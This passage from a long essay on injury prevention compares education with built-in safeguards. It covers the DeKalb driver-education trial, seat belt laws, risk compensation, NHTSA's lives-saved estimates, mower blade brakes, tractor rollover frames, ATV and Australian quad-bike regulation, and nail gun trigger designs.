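| After | Heavy bleeding | Leaking fuel tank, jammed doors | No telephone nearby, hospital an hour away |

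Driver education mainly addresses human factors before a crash, the top left cell of Haddon's matrix. A guardrail or a collapsing steering column might save a driver even if the lessons had failed completely. The matrix lists possible remedies but doesn't rank them. *Extending classic Haddon's matrix for road safety promotion* (Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues, 2019) sorted 76 factors that 57 articles had linked to road injuries, and placed 41 of them before the crash. These figures count the factors researchers have written about, not the injuries each factor causes.

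*A life course approach to injury prevention* puts seat belts in two cells of its version of the matrix, with having a belt listed as a feature of the vehicle and wearing it as something the person does.

### Nader and the laws of 1966

In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of putting style and cost ahead of safety. He also criticized the government for standards so lax that only a perfect driver could avoid an accident, according to ABC 17 News. His best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for loss of control, but NHTSA tests in 1972 found that it handled no worse than comparable cars. Nader's larger argument did not depend on the Corvair, since drivers of other cars hit the same kinds of steering columns and dashboards in crashes.

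In 1966 Congress passed two safety laws that together covered vehicle design and driver training. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the federal government to set minimum standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms, which favored performance standards over prescribed designs. The Highway Safety Act, which dealt with state programs, made driver education a priority and offered states matching funds for it. Haddon became the first head of the new federal safety agencies, which later became NHTSA.

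The first set of vehicle standards took effect in January 1968. New cars had to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, and door locks that stayed shut in a crash. Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA statistician, notes in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that carmakers had already improved many door locks under industry standards earlier in the 1960s.

States spent their driver-education grants mostly on expanding the courses and very little on improving or evaluating them. At the peak, around 1970, up to 14,000 high schools taught more than two million teenagers a year, about 70 percent of those eligible, but nobody yet knew whether the courses were preventing crashes.

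### The DeKalb County trial

NHTSA paid for the largest randomized trial of driver education ever run. Researchers listed more than 1,700 things drivers do and had safety experts rate how much each mattered. The researchers built a long course around the important ones, with 70 to 80 hours of teaching in classrooms, in simulators, on a practice range and on the road, some of it at night. A short course of 20 to 30 hours taught little more than what students needed to pass the license test and gave them one hour on public roads.

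The trial took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, near Atlanta, over three school years starting in 1978. Only students who wanted a license as soon as possible could take part. The researchers grouped them by school, sex, grades and family background, then randomly assigned 5,464 to the long course, 5,430 to the short course and 5,444 to a control group that got no driver education from the school. Twenty-five instructors, each with ten weeks of preparation, taught both courses at four purpose-built centers. The project cost more than $4 million. The trial therefore had a fair chance of detecting a benefit if good driver education could prevent crashes.

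The planners had hoped for 10 to 15 percent fewer crashes. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, reports crashes over two to four years. Of the 10,894 students assigned to either course, 3,000 (27.5 percent) had at least one crash as a driver, compared with 1,456 of 5,444 (26.7 percent) in the control group. The ratio of the two rates is 1.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.09, so the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 2 percent.

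Some of the students never took the full course, and only 69 percent of those assigned to training both finished it and got a license. Even if all the benefit went to that 69 percent, a 2 percent reduction overall would mean a reduction of only about 3 percent for them.

Several teams analyzed the DeKalb data and reached different conclusions:

- The original evaluators, Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983), in *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, found that students from both courses had fewer crashes in their first six months of licensed driving. One re-analysis put the reduction at 13.1 percent. It had disappeared by the end of the first year.
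- A follow-up of up to six years found about 6 percent fewer crashes among students from the short course than among controls, a statistically significant difference, but no significant reduction for the long course.
- Lund and colleagues (1986) found that students assigned to the long course were significantly *more* likely to crash than controls.

These results differ mainly because the analysts counted different students. Driver education led more students to get licenses, and to get them sooner. In Roberts and Kwan's figures, 87 percent of trained students got licenses, compared with 84.3 percent of controls. Lund and colleagues counted everyone the researchers had assigned to a group, so crashes due to earlier licensing counted against the course. The six-month result covers only licensed students.

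Comparing only licensed drivers undoes the random assignment, because the course affects who gets a license. Suppose 84 of every 100 students would get one anyway, and the course persuades three more who have little need to drive. Those three add to the number of licensed drivers but have hardly any crashes, so crashes per licensed driver go down even though nobody drives any better. Something like this may have happened in DeKalb, where licensed students in the control group reported driving more than those from the courses.

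Dividing Roberts and Kwan's crash counts by their license counts gives 31.5 percent for the trained students and 31.7 percent for the controls. The trained groups' extra licenses are therefore enough to explain their slightly higher crash count, although this rough calculation ignores how long each student had been driving.

Lund and colleagues counted the right students for a school board deciding whether to offer a course, since the course itself leads to earlier licensing. But their analysis treats the extra driving only as a danger, when it also has benefits, such as letting a teenager drive to a job. The six-month result matters more to parents whose child will get a license on the same day either way. It may be real, since any effect of lessons should be strongest at first. But the short course did at least as well as the long one, which is hard to explain if the teaching caused the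 result.

In 1981 Congress told NHTSA to concentrate state grants on the programs that worked best. NHTSA left driver education off the list, mainly because of the DeKalb study, and many high schools dropped their courses.

### Driver education since DeKalb

The two other, much smaller trials in Roberts and Kwan's review also found no benefit. In an Australian trial of 779 young men, 42 percent of both the trained and the untrained had a crash. In New Zealand, 16 percent of trained students crashed, against 14.5 percent of the others, and the confidence interval (0.76 to 1.59) is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The New Zealand trial found a much clearer effect on licensing. Trained boys got their licenses 111 days after joining the trial, against 300 for untrained boys, and trained girls after 105 days, against 415 for untrained girls.

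Roberts and Kwan concluded that schools should not offer driver education outside a randomized trial. They had good evidence that it doesn't prevent many crashes, but weaker evidence that it causes crashes, because all three of their confidence intervals are consistent with no effect.

Courses for people who already have licenses do no better. Cochrane's *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes* covers 24 randomized trials, most of which tested courses for drivers with bad records. Fifteen of the trials reported data on crashes, and their pooled risk ratio was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01). With close to 300,000 participants for some outcomes, the reviewers could rule out even a modest benefit. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview of systematic reviews, also reported no reduction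 in crashes from driver education.

Some studies without random assignment are more encouraging. After Denmark introduced a demanding compulsory course in 1986, crashes fell 35 percent among the drivers it affected and 17 percent among drivers aged 25 to 54. If crashes would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage in both groups, the affected drivers had about 22 percent fewer than expected. In Oregon, the AAA Foundation compared the records of 94,342 teenagers and found that those who had taken driver education had 4.3 percent fewer collisions and 39.3 percent fewer traffic convictions. The much larger difference in convictions suggests that law-abiding teenagers may simply have been more likely to take the course.

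Louisiana's driver-education requirement reduced crashes by discouraging teenagers from getting licenses. From 1993, 15-year-olds who wanted a license had to take a 26-hour course costing several hundred dollars. About a third fewer got licenses, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 percent, although crashes per *licensed* 15-year-old rose. Graduated licensing limits risk more deliberately, for instance by barring new drivers from driving late at night without an adult. Smith reports that most evaluations of such systems found 5 to 10 percent fewer crashes.

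Graduated licensing may also make driver education less harmful, because it delays licenses for everyone. This is one reason to test the courses again. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial under way in Pennsylvania, with about 333 learners in each of three groups. One group gets six hours with a professional instructor, another gets online training in spotting hazards, and the third gets an online course that teaches no driving skills. The trial should finish collecting its main data in December 2027. It is too small to measure a modest change in crashes, so its main safety outcome is how often new drivers brake hard, which is linked to crash risk. However, the DeKalb study showed that courses can improve other measures without preventing crashes.

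### Getting people to wear seat belts

By 1968 new cars had to have seat belts, but nothing made people wear them. In the early 1980s, well under one driver in five did.

The government first tried to close this gap with an interlock, which kept most new cars of the 1974 model year from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported in 1975 that more than half the drivers observed in these cars were wearing belts, about twice the share in the previous year's models. But the interlock also infuriated many people. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Some owners disconnected the system or left the belts permanently buckled behind them. In October 1974 Congress banned any federal standard that required an interlock or a warning buzzer lasting more than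 eight seconds.

Regulators had also been working on automatic restraints, which would protect people even if they did nothing. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase these in from the 1982 model year. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant as the door closes. The department expected most cars to get airbags. By 1981, however, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently. NHTSA, now under the Reagan administration, withdrew the rule that October, arguing that it could no longer be sure the benefits would justify the cost.

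Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The industry had waged what the Court called "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag", but its opposition did not justify dropping that option.

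A five-justice majority also faulted NHTSA's reasoning about the belts. An automatic belt stays on until someone detaches it, so people who don't bother to buckle an ordinary belt might not bother to detach an automatic one. Belt use had more than doubled in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts. NHTSA replied that the owners had chosen those belts and that most of the cars also had an interlock. These were reasonable grounds for expecting a smaller increase in other cars, but the majority held that they didn't justify assuming almost no increase.

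The department's next rule, in 1984, again phased in automatic restraints, but would cancel the requirement if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws, which gave carmakers a reason to lobby for them. New York passed the first such law that year, and most other states followed. Too few of the laws met the federal conditions to cancel the requirement, so the country got both belt laws and automatic restraints.

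Kahane estimates that safety technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, the fastest rise in the period he studied, and he attributes the rise to the belt laws. Cars had not improved enough in four years to explain it, and most cars on the road in 1988 had ordinary belts. A three-point belt, with a lap and a shoulder strap, reduces a driver's risk of death by 42 percent in the head-on crashes Kahane uses as an example. If 14 percent of drivers wear one and all drivers are equally at risk, deaths in such crashes are about 6 percent lower than if no one did. At 86 percent use, the level in 2012, they are about 36 percent lower.

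Widespread seat belt use required a good design, a law and a habit. Without the design, the law would have had nothing effective to enforce. Police can check only a tiny fraction of trips, so high use also depends on people buckling up when nobody is watching. The interlock was meant to make drivers buckle up on every trip, before most of them had accepted doing so. The state laws were easier to ignore, but they lasted long enough for the habit to spread.

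Belts are also an exception to the rule that automatic safeguards do better than user-dependent ones. Kahane estimates that belts saved 15,485 lives in 2012 and frontal airbags saved 2,930, although more than 90 percent of cars and light trucks had airbags. Belts keep people in their seats in many kinds of crash, including rollovers, while frontal airbags help mainly in frontal crashes. Early airbags could also endanger children in the front seat. A safeguard that people must remember to use can save more lives than an automatic one if it protects them better and most people use it.

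### Peltzman and risk compensation

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that the federal standards had saved no lives overall. He reasoned that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, so they drive faster when a belt or a softer dashboard makes a crash less deadly for them. The faster driving puts pedestrians, whom these features do not protect, at greater risk.

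Peltzman fitted a statistical model to US road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He used the model to estimate what the death rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the new devices, but Peltzman found that the actual rate roughly matched his projection. The yearly figures suggested that fewer car occupants had died, while pedestrian deaths and nonfatal crashes had increased. A comparison between states did not show the same reduction in occupant deaths.

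The method depends heavily on the projection. Many things changed on American roads in those seven years, and an error of 20 percent would be enough to hide the whole expected benefit. Robertson replied in 1977 that Peltzman had included deaths of motorcyclists and truck occupants, whose vehicles the car standards did not cover. Motorcycling was growing quickly, so motorcyclist deaths could hide lives saved in cars.

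Belt laws later allowed a better test, because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared states as belt use rose and found that it reduced deaths overall, though by less than NHTSA had claimed. They found no sign that drivers had become more careless toward people outside the car, which fits the behavioral studies that the National Academies had reviewed in 1985.

Full compensation has also become less plausible as cars have improved. Kahane estimates that, with the same driver on the same roads, the average vehicle of 2012 had a 56 percent lower risk of death for its occupants than one from the late 1950s. To cancel out that improvement, drivers would have to get into nearly 2.3 times as many potentially fatal crashes per mile. Pedestrian deaths should then have risen sharply, but they fell by about half between 1980 and 2009, while belt use rose from roughly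 one driver in ten to more than four in five. People walking less may explain some of that fall, and pedestrian deaths have risen again since. Partial compensation remains possible, and training can cause it too, since some advanced driving courses seem to make young drivers overconfident.

### How NHTSA counts lives saved

NHTSA most recently estimated that vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 (*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*). That year, 36,355 people died on US roads (IIHS, *Fatality Facts 2024*).

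Nobody can count deaths that didn't happen, so the agency's statisticians work backward from those that did. Kahane's 2015 paper, which put the total for 1960 through 2012 at 613,501, shows how. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Comparisons of crashes in similar cars with and without each device suggest that airbags reduce the risk of death in these crashes by 25.3 percent, belts by 42 percent and the steering columns by 12.1 percent. The calculation removes one device at a time, newest first:

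- without airbags, 381 ÷ (1 − 0.253) ≈ 510 deaths
- without belts as well, 510 ÷ (1 − 0.42) ≈ 879 deaths
- without the steering columns as well, 879 ÷ (1 − 0.121) ≈ 1,000 deaths

The three devices together therefore saved about 619 lives. Removing them in a different order gives the same total but a different number of lives saved for each device. Kahane calls the method "a leap of faith" in one respect, because nobody can identify the 619 survivors.

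The calculation also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars, so it isn't evidence against Peltzman's argument. If belts did make drivers reckless, more belted drivers would die, and the formula would then give a higher estimate of lives saved. Kahane acknowledges that if far more people had been dying, the public might also have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of the deaths.

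Regulation doesn't deserve all the credit either. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), one of the reports behind the new estimate, attributes 37 percent of the benefits by value to equipment that makers installed voluntarily rather than because of the federal standards. Much of the rest depended on state belt laws and on the people who obeyed them. The case for the equipment is still strong. It cost about $1 trillion over 52 years, including extra fuel, and saved $3.7 trillion in medical bills, lost work, property damage and other economic costs. Adding a value for lost life and health raises the benefits to $17.3 trillion.

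Driving behavior still has a large effect on road deaths. Between 2019 and 2021, the US road death rate rose by almost a quarter, from 1.11 to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars on the road had barely changed in two years, so most of the increase must have come from who was driving, and how, when and where they drove. By 2024 the rate had fallen to 1.19. Electronic stability control and automatic braking now intervene when some drivers make mistakes.

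## Mowers, tractors and all-terrain vehicles, 1970s to 2020s

In the early 1970s Congress created two agencies to deal with dangerous machines other than cars. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 set up OSHA, which regulates employers. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 set up the CPSC, which regulates the companies that make and sell household goods. OSHA can order employers to guard machines and train the people who run them. The CPSC can set performance standards, require warnings, and ban or recall products, but it has no power over how buyers use them. A landscaping firm may therefore have to train an employee to use a mower that a homeowner can use without reading the manual.

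The CPSC covers about 15,000 product categories. Adler (2017) explained in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that the agency must seek an adequate voluntary standard from industry before it imposes its own. It must also find that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.

### The three-second mower blade

A walk-behind rotary mower spins a blade under a metal deck, within reach of the user's feet. Users can also touch the blade with their hands when they clear wet grass from a clogged chute. CPSC (1974) estimated that power mowers sent 60,500 people a year to emergency rooms. The commission invited outside groups to draft a standard and accepted an offer from Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*.

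CPSC's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers* describes the standard's two main provisions. To prevent injuries during mowing, the blade must be out of reach of a probe shaped like a human foot, which testers push at the back of the mower and at the chute. To prevent injuries after the user leaves the handle, the blade must turn only while the user holds a control, and must stop within three seconds of release.

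The control is usually a bar that the user squeezes against the handle. Letting go applies a brake. In the cheaper design, the brake stops both the blade and the engine. In the other, a clutch disconnects the blade and the engine keeps running, so the user can empty the grass catcher without restarting, as CPSC's *Power Lawnmowers* explains. The agency originally wanted the clutch on any mower without a powered restart. People who have to pull a starter cord after every pause have a reason to tie the bar down. In 1981 Congress made the agency accept the cheaper design as well.

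A blade that turns 3,000 times a minute and slows evenly to a stop over three seconds will make about 75 more turns, enough to injure a hand that is already in the chute. The three-second rule works because the handle keeps the user a few feet away, and the blade should have stopped by the time the user has walked around to it. Users have to let go of the handle to reach the blade anyway, so the safeguard takes no extra effort, although they can still bypass it with a piece of string. It does not protect a child who runs up while someone else is holding the handle.

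Users seem to have liked this safeguard, unlike the saw guards that hid the line of the cut. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) cites a government study in which almost all users of brake-clutch mowers appreciated the safety features. For instance, they could stop the blade before crossing gravel so that it didn't throw stones. The study did not cover the cheaper design.

Mowers made after December 1979 had to carry warning labels, but only those made after June 1982 had to meet the blade requirement, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015). CPSC later estimated emergency-room injuries from walk-behind power mowers at 35,000 a year. That is 42 percent below the 1974 figure, but the earlier estimate covered power mowers in general, so part of the drop comes from counting fewer kinds of machine. Both totals also include injuries that a blade brake would not prevent. The brake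 very probably saves fingers, because the mechanism is so direct, but these figures can't show how many.

### Frames for tractors

A farm tractor sits high off the ground, so it can tip onto its side on a slope or at the edge of a ditch. A heavy load behind can also tip it over backward. The driver rarely has time to jump clear before the machine lands on top. Overturns are the leading cause of death in American agriculture, according to *An exploration of rollover protective structures (ROPS) rebate program media coverage*, and *Energy Absorption in Actual Tractor Rollovers with Different Tire Configurations* cites a conservative estimate of 120 deaths a year.

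A rollover protective structure is a strong bar, frame or cab that takes the impact and keeps the tractor from crushing the space around the seat. *Improving Tractor Safety* explains that the frame also helps stop the tractor from rolling further downhill, while a seat belt keeps the driver inside the protected space. A frame alone still saves some drivers, but without a belt the driver can fall out and end up under the tractor or the frame. According to the rebate study, a frame and belt together are 99 percent effective in preventing deaths and serious injuries.

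The frame doesn't make the tractor less likely to tip. *A Solution to Prevent and Minimize the Consequences of Accidents* points out that a badly hurt driver in a remote area may wait hours for anyone to notice. That delay belongs in the "after" row of Haddon's matrix.

Some frames fold down to let the tractor pass under orchard branches or into a poultry house. Folding makes an automatic safeguard depend on the user, who has to raise the frame again. In Italy, rollovers in the field accounted for about three quarters of tractor deaths from 2010 to 2018, and *Machinery Safety and Ergonomics* reports that most happened with the frame missing or disabled, for instance because it was folded down. A driver who wears a seat belt with the frame down may be worse off than one without a belt, since the belt holds the driver where the tractor will land.

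Sweden was the first country to require rollover frames on tractors, starting with new ones and later including old ones, and rollover deaths fell to a small fraction of their former rate. The United States did less about old tractors. From 1976, OSHA required frames on most newly built tractors that employees drive, and required employers to instruct the drivers. But OSHA's rules don't protect farmers who work for themselves, and Congress has long barred the agency from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees. Manufacturers have fitted frames as standard since 1985, but tractors last for decades, and *A Solution to Prevent and Minimize the Consequences of Accidents* cites an estimate of 1.6 million American tractors still without one.

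Owners can add a frame to an old machine, which is unusual for a safeguard. It bolts to the axle or chassis and doesn't interact with the engine, steering or controls. The tractor needs only mounting points strong enough to take the load, which many older models have. A mower brake has to act on the blade or the engine, so adding one to an old mower would mean rebuilding much of it, probably for more than a new mower costs. Adding a collapsing steering column to a 1955 sedan would also be impractical. Most safeguards therefore spread only as fast as people replace their machines, which can be quick for cheap mowers and very slow for tractors.

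A rough calculation shows why retrofitting is worthwhile and why few farmers rush to do it. If all 120 deaths a year happened on the 1.6 million tractors without frames, the yearly risk would be about one death per 13,300 tractors. One farmer can easily ignore that risk, but over 20 years it comes to about one death per 670 tractors. CPSC staff have valued a life at $5 million in their cost estimates, according to *All-Terrain Vehicles* (2010), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. At that value, a frame and belt that prevented nearly all of these deaths would be worth about $7,500 per tractor. The true figure is lower because some of the 120 died on tractors with frames and some drivers won't wear the belt, although the estimate also leaves out injuries.

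New York State started a rebate program in 2006 to help farmers pay for rollover protection frames. It also runs a hotline that identifies the right kit for each tractor, and a marketing campaign about overturns. The campaign is a form of safety education, but it only has to persuade farmers to buy a frame once, rather than to drive carefully on every slope. Its success is also easier to check, because the program can count frames.

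### Three-wheelers and free lessons

An all-terrain vehicle, or ATV, is an off-road machine with fat, soft tires, handlebars and a seat the rider straddles. Riders control it partly with their weight, leaning into turns and moving forward on climbs. According to GAO, the CPSC considers riding "deceptively easy" and says that even at 20 or 30 miles per hour it can take as much skill as driving a car. This made ATVs a promising case for training.

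Most early ATVs had three wheels. By April 1985 the CPSC knew of 161 deaths in a little over three years, and it estimated 66,956 emergency-room injuries for 1984. In 1987 it sued the five main distributors, calling ATVs an imminent hazard. The distributors settled through consent decrees, court-enforced agreements that ran for ten years from April 1988. CPSC's *All Terrain Vehicles; Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2005) sets out the terms. The distributors stopped selling three-wheelers. They offered a free riding course to buyers and their families, and paid for warning labels, safety videos, television spots and a four-foot-square poster in each dealership giving the number of deaths. They also agreed to use their "best efforts" to keep adult-sized machines from riders under 16.

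Consumer groups had wanted the companies to buy back the machines people already owned, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Makers to End Sales of 3-Wheel ATVs and Give Safety Training*. The settlement covered only unsold stock, so three-wheelers stayed in use for years. They made up 54 percent of ATVs in 1989 and 22 percent in 1997.

The settlement gave the CPSC a national training program that it could not have imposed on riders by rule. The decrees required companies to offer the course, but riders did not have to take it. In a 1997 survey of 464 drivers, published in CPSC's *All-Terrain Vehicle Exposure, Injury, Death, and Risk Studies* (1998), 11 percent had attended some kind of organized training program, and another 12 percent had received some instruction from a dealer or salesperson.

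The share of eligible buyers who accepted the offer may have been higher than that 11 percent. About half of the ATVs in use dated from before the decrees, and 42 percent had come from a previous owner rather than a dealer. If only a third of drivers had ever been offered the course, a third of them accepting would give about 11 percent overall. Even so, the course did not reach most ATV riders, including nearly everyone who bought second-hand.

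The same studies provide only weak evidence that training prevents injuries. About 4 percent of injured drivers had received any formal or dealer training, against 23 percent of drivers in general. Taken at face value, those figures mean that training cut the odds of injury by about 86 percent. But 4 percent of the 227 injured drivers is about nine people, and the trained drivers had chosen to take the course, as in the early studies of driver education. Many of the injured were also children riding machines too big for them. When the CPSC used a regression to separate the influences on risk, it reported effects of age, sex, experience, type of use and number of wheels, but not of training.

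Other things being equal, three-wheelers carried 2.5 to 3 times the risk of four-wheelers, which helps explain why emergency-room injuries per 100 ATVs fell from 5.4 in 1985 to 2.5 in 1989 and 1.5 in 1997. If a three-wheeler is three times as dangerous, the average ATV has 2.08 times the risk of a four-wheeler when 54 percent of ATVs are three-wheelers (0.54 × 3 + 0.46), and 1.44 times the risk when 22 percent are, a reduction of 31 percent. If a three-wheeler is only 2.5 times as dangerous, the reduction is 27 percent. The injury rate fell by 40 percent between 1989 and 1997, so the decline of three-wheelers accounts for most of that drop. Training, warnings, more experienced riders and a smaller share of child drivers together account for the rest.

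The steeper fall before 1989 is harder to explain. Even if every ATV in 1985 had three wheels, the shift away from three-wheelers could have reduced injuries by only about 31 percent, but the rate fell by 54 percent. The decrees had been in force for less than two years by the end of 1989, so the free course can't have done much either. Sales had more than tripled between 1980 and 1985, which put many beginners on the machines at once, and beginners have more accidents. Publicity about the deaths may also have made people more careful or discouraged them from riding.

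When the decrees expired in 1998, the main distributors promised to continue most of the measures, including the training offer, the labels and the age limits. Injuries then doubled, from 52,800 in 1997 to 110,100 in 2001. People were riding more, but injuries per hour of riding also rose by about 40 percent. The machines were getting bigger and more powerful, and the agency could not repeat the gain from ending sales of three-wheelers.

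GAO found that injuries per vehicle fell by a third between 1999 and 2008, while the number of ATVs nearly tripled. Nobody had measured how much people rode each one, so some of that fall may be because each vehicle was ridden less. Estimated deaths rose from 534 in 1999 to 816 in 2007. At least 83 percent of the people killed in 2005 were not wearing helmets, although the machines had labels with instructions to wear one.

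By 2010 first-time buyers also received an incentive worth at least $100 to take the free course, which lasts about four to five and a half hours. State requirements could be much weaker. West Virginia required riders under 18 to complete a safety awareness course, but an official told GAO that certification involved watching a ten-minute video and that children as young as five had passed. GAO investigators also posed as customers, and seven of ten dealers were willing to sell them an adult-sized ATV for a child.

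In 2008 Congress made the industry's design standard compulsory and effectively banned new three-wheelers. It also required every manufacturer and distributor to file a safety plan with the CPSC. The plans include free training, but riders could still skip it. Several safety officials and advocates told GAO that education needs to be backed by enforcement. On West Virginia's Hatfield-McCoy Trails, where rangers enforce rules on helmets, speed, alcohol and children, three riders had died since 2000, compared with 50 to 60 a year statewide. The comparison is only suggestive because it doesn't account for miles ridden.

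### Australia's quad-bike standard

Australians call ATVs quad bikes, and many farmers use them for work. In a University of Sydney study of 161 work-related quad bike deaths between 2001 and 2024, 95 percent happened on farms and 65 percent involved rollovers. Crushing and asphyxiation caused more than half of the deaths, and head injuries caused a quarter. These figures come from Scimex's press release on the study, *Quad bike deaths have reduced since Aussie safety standards changed in 2019*.

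Quad bike riders have to move around to balance, so a seat belt is impractical, and without a belt an enclosing frame like a tractor's can do as much harm as good. The usual substitute is an operator protection device, a bar behind the seat that is meant to hold an overturned quad off the rider. Australia's 2019 standard, which took full effect in October 2021, requires one on every new quad bike and every imported second-hand one. It also sets a minimum level of stability and requires safety warnings.

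The manufacturers objected. Suzuki Australia's *Suzuki's position on new ATV safety standards* argued for compulsory helmets, rider training, and bans on under-age riders, passengers and riding drunk. Honda took much the same view, and the industry warned that the bars might give riders a false sense of security, according to Cycle Gear's *Australia's ATV safety debate*. Companies also questioned whether the bars worked at all, and some evidence supported them. *Risk factors associated with quadbike crashes*, a systematic review, cites a computer simulation by Zellner with a risk/benefit figure of 492 percent, meaning that protective structures would cause nearly five times as much harm as they prevented. The review also says that heavy structures reduce stability, but that simple bars tend to stop a quad from rolling completely over.

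The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the standard, says it has found no reliable evidence against the bars. The ACCC also could not have adopted most of the manufacturers' alternative. According to ACCC (2026), a product standard cannot require training or helmets, set age limits, or even make owners leave the bar on after purchase. The CPSC faces much the same limits. Governments can pass helmet and age rules under other laws and still require bars.

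Polaris, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki stopped supplying quads to Australia in 2021, bikesales reports. Polaris said customers were already moving to side-by-side vehicles, which have a steering wheel, seat belts and an enclosing frame (Just 4x4s' *Polaris to exit Australian ATV market*). The National Farmers Federation said it was disappointed that the companies would rather leave than meet the standard, according to Grain Central. Other suppliers stayed, and in the second year of inspections, 94 percent of the new quads that regulators assessed complied (ACCC's *Quad bike safety checks show improved compliance*).

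The Sydney researchers found that work-related deaths had dropped nationally by 2024, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence either way because the numbers are so small. At about seven deaths a year, a four-year period has about 27. By the formula from the power-saw example, deaths would have to fall to about 14 in the next four years before chance became an unlikely explanation. The standard could hardly have halved deaths so soon. If one quad in five had a bar by then and the bars prevented half of rollover deaths, total deaths would fall by only 6 or 7 percent, which is fewer than two deaths in four years. The manufacturers' departure also complicates the comparison, since some farmers who would have bought quads now drive side-by-sides, and deaths in those don't count as quad-bike deaths.

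Rollovers were the leading cause of quad deaths at work from 2011 to 2020, but their share has fallen since 2021 and collisions have overtaken them. Bars and better stability should produce this pattern, because they are meant to reduce deaths from rollovers and do little about collisions. However, the ACCC warns that the data can't establish the cause.

Victoria provides the best evidence, because its workplace regulator acted on quads already in use. It told employers to fit bars wherever there was a risk of rollover, or use a safer vehicle, and issued notices to those who did neither. Honda, Yamaha, Kawasaki, Suzuki and BRP went to the state's Supreme Court to stop it, according to Rural News Group's *Calls for farm vehicle safety tales*, but dropped the case in 2019. Rollover deaths then fell significantly in Victoria, by more than in any other state, while total quad deaths at work rose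 slightly in New South Wales. Victoria's inspectors were also stricter about helmets and maintenance, so the bars may not account for the whole fall. But helmets can't explain much of a fall in crushing deaths, and the most likely reason is that far more of Victoria's old quads had bars.

Elsewhere, most old quads are probably still unprotected. In late 2025 the ACCC's deputy chair, Mick Keogh, said that hundreds of thousands of older bikes without rollover protection were likely to be in use (Beef Central). Safe Work Australia (2026), the national workplace-safety policy body, counted 245 quad-bike deaths of all kinds since 2011, ten of them in the first 14 weeks of 2026. The average had been about 16 a year.

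That April it began consulting on rules for all quads in workplaces, old and new. Safe Work Australia's *Improving the safety of quad bikes used in the workplace* (2026) proposes compulsory bars and helmets, a ban on passengers on single-rider quads, and a minimum age of 16. The proposal combines the bars the manufacturers opposed with most of the measures they wanted instead. The manufacturers had a good case for the helmet rule and the age limit. An economic analysis for the consultation estimated that the benefits of each would be about four times the costs, according to the Queensland Farmers' Federation's *Quad Bike Safety* (2026). The federation also notes that 86 percent of the dead whose helmet use was known had not worn one. That figure is weak evidence of how well helmets work unless one also knows how many surviving riders go without.

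The federation, which represents more than 13,000 farmers, supports the whole package. Queensland already requires helmets and bans passengers and under-age riders, and the federation says farms have adapted with little disruption. It wants safety campaigns to continue but not to replace rules, because a decade of voluntary measures has not changed behavior consistently enough. It also asks for rebates and at least 18 months' notice before the bar requirement is enforced, since small farms would struggle most to pay for fitting bars to the quads they already own.

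## Nail guns and the studies that compared training with design

Few researchers have compared training with a built-in safeguard for the same tool and the same workers. Hester Lipscomb, an injury epidemiologist at Duke University, did so in a series of nail gun studies, working with two union carpenters, James Nolan and Dennis Patterson. American carpenters use these guns, most of which run on compressed air, to build the wooden frames of houses. The guns take so little skill that contractors often give them to beginners. Most injuries are punctures to the hand or fingers, but nails have also entered hearts and brains.

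### Two kinds of trigger

A nail gun has a trigger and, at its nose, a contact piece that moves in when the user presses the gun against the wood. The gun fires only when both are pressed. The two common designs differ in whether the user must press them in a particular order.

On a contact-trip nail gun, a carpenter can hold the trigger down and bounce the nose along a board, firing a nail at every touch. This is called bump nailing. On a sequential gun, the carpenter has to press the nose against the wood first and then pull the trigger for each nail.

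A nail gun balances at the trigger, so people naturally carry it with a finger there. If the nose of a contact-trip gun bumps a knee or a coworker while the trigger is down, the gun fires. Recoil can also make it fire an unintended second nail. The gun bounces off the wood, and if the nose comes down again before the user releases the trigger, another nail goes into whatever the nose hits. A sequential gun doesn't fire in either case, because the trigger was already down when the nose made contact.

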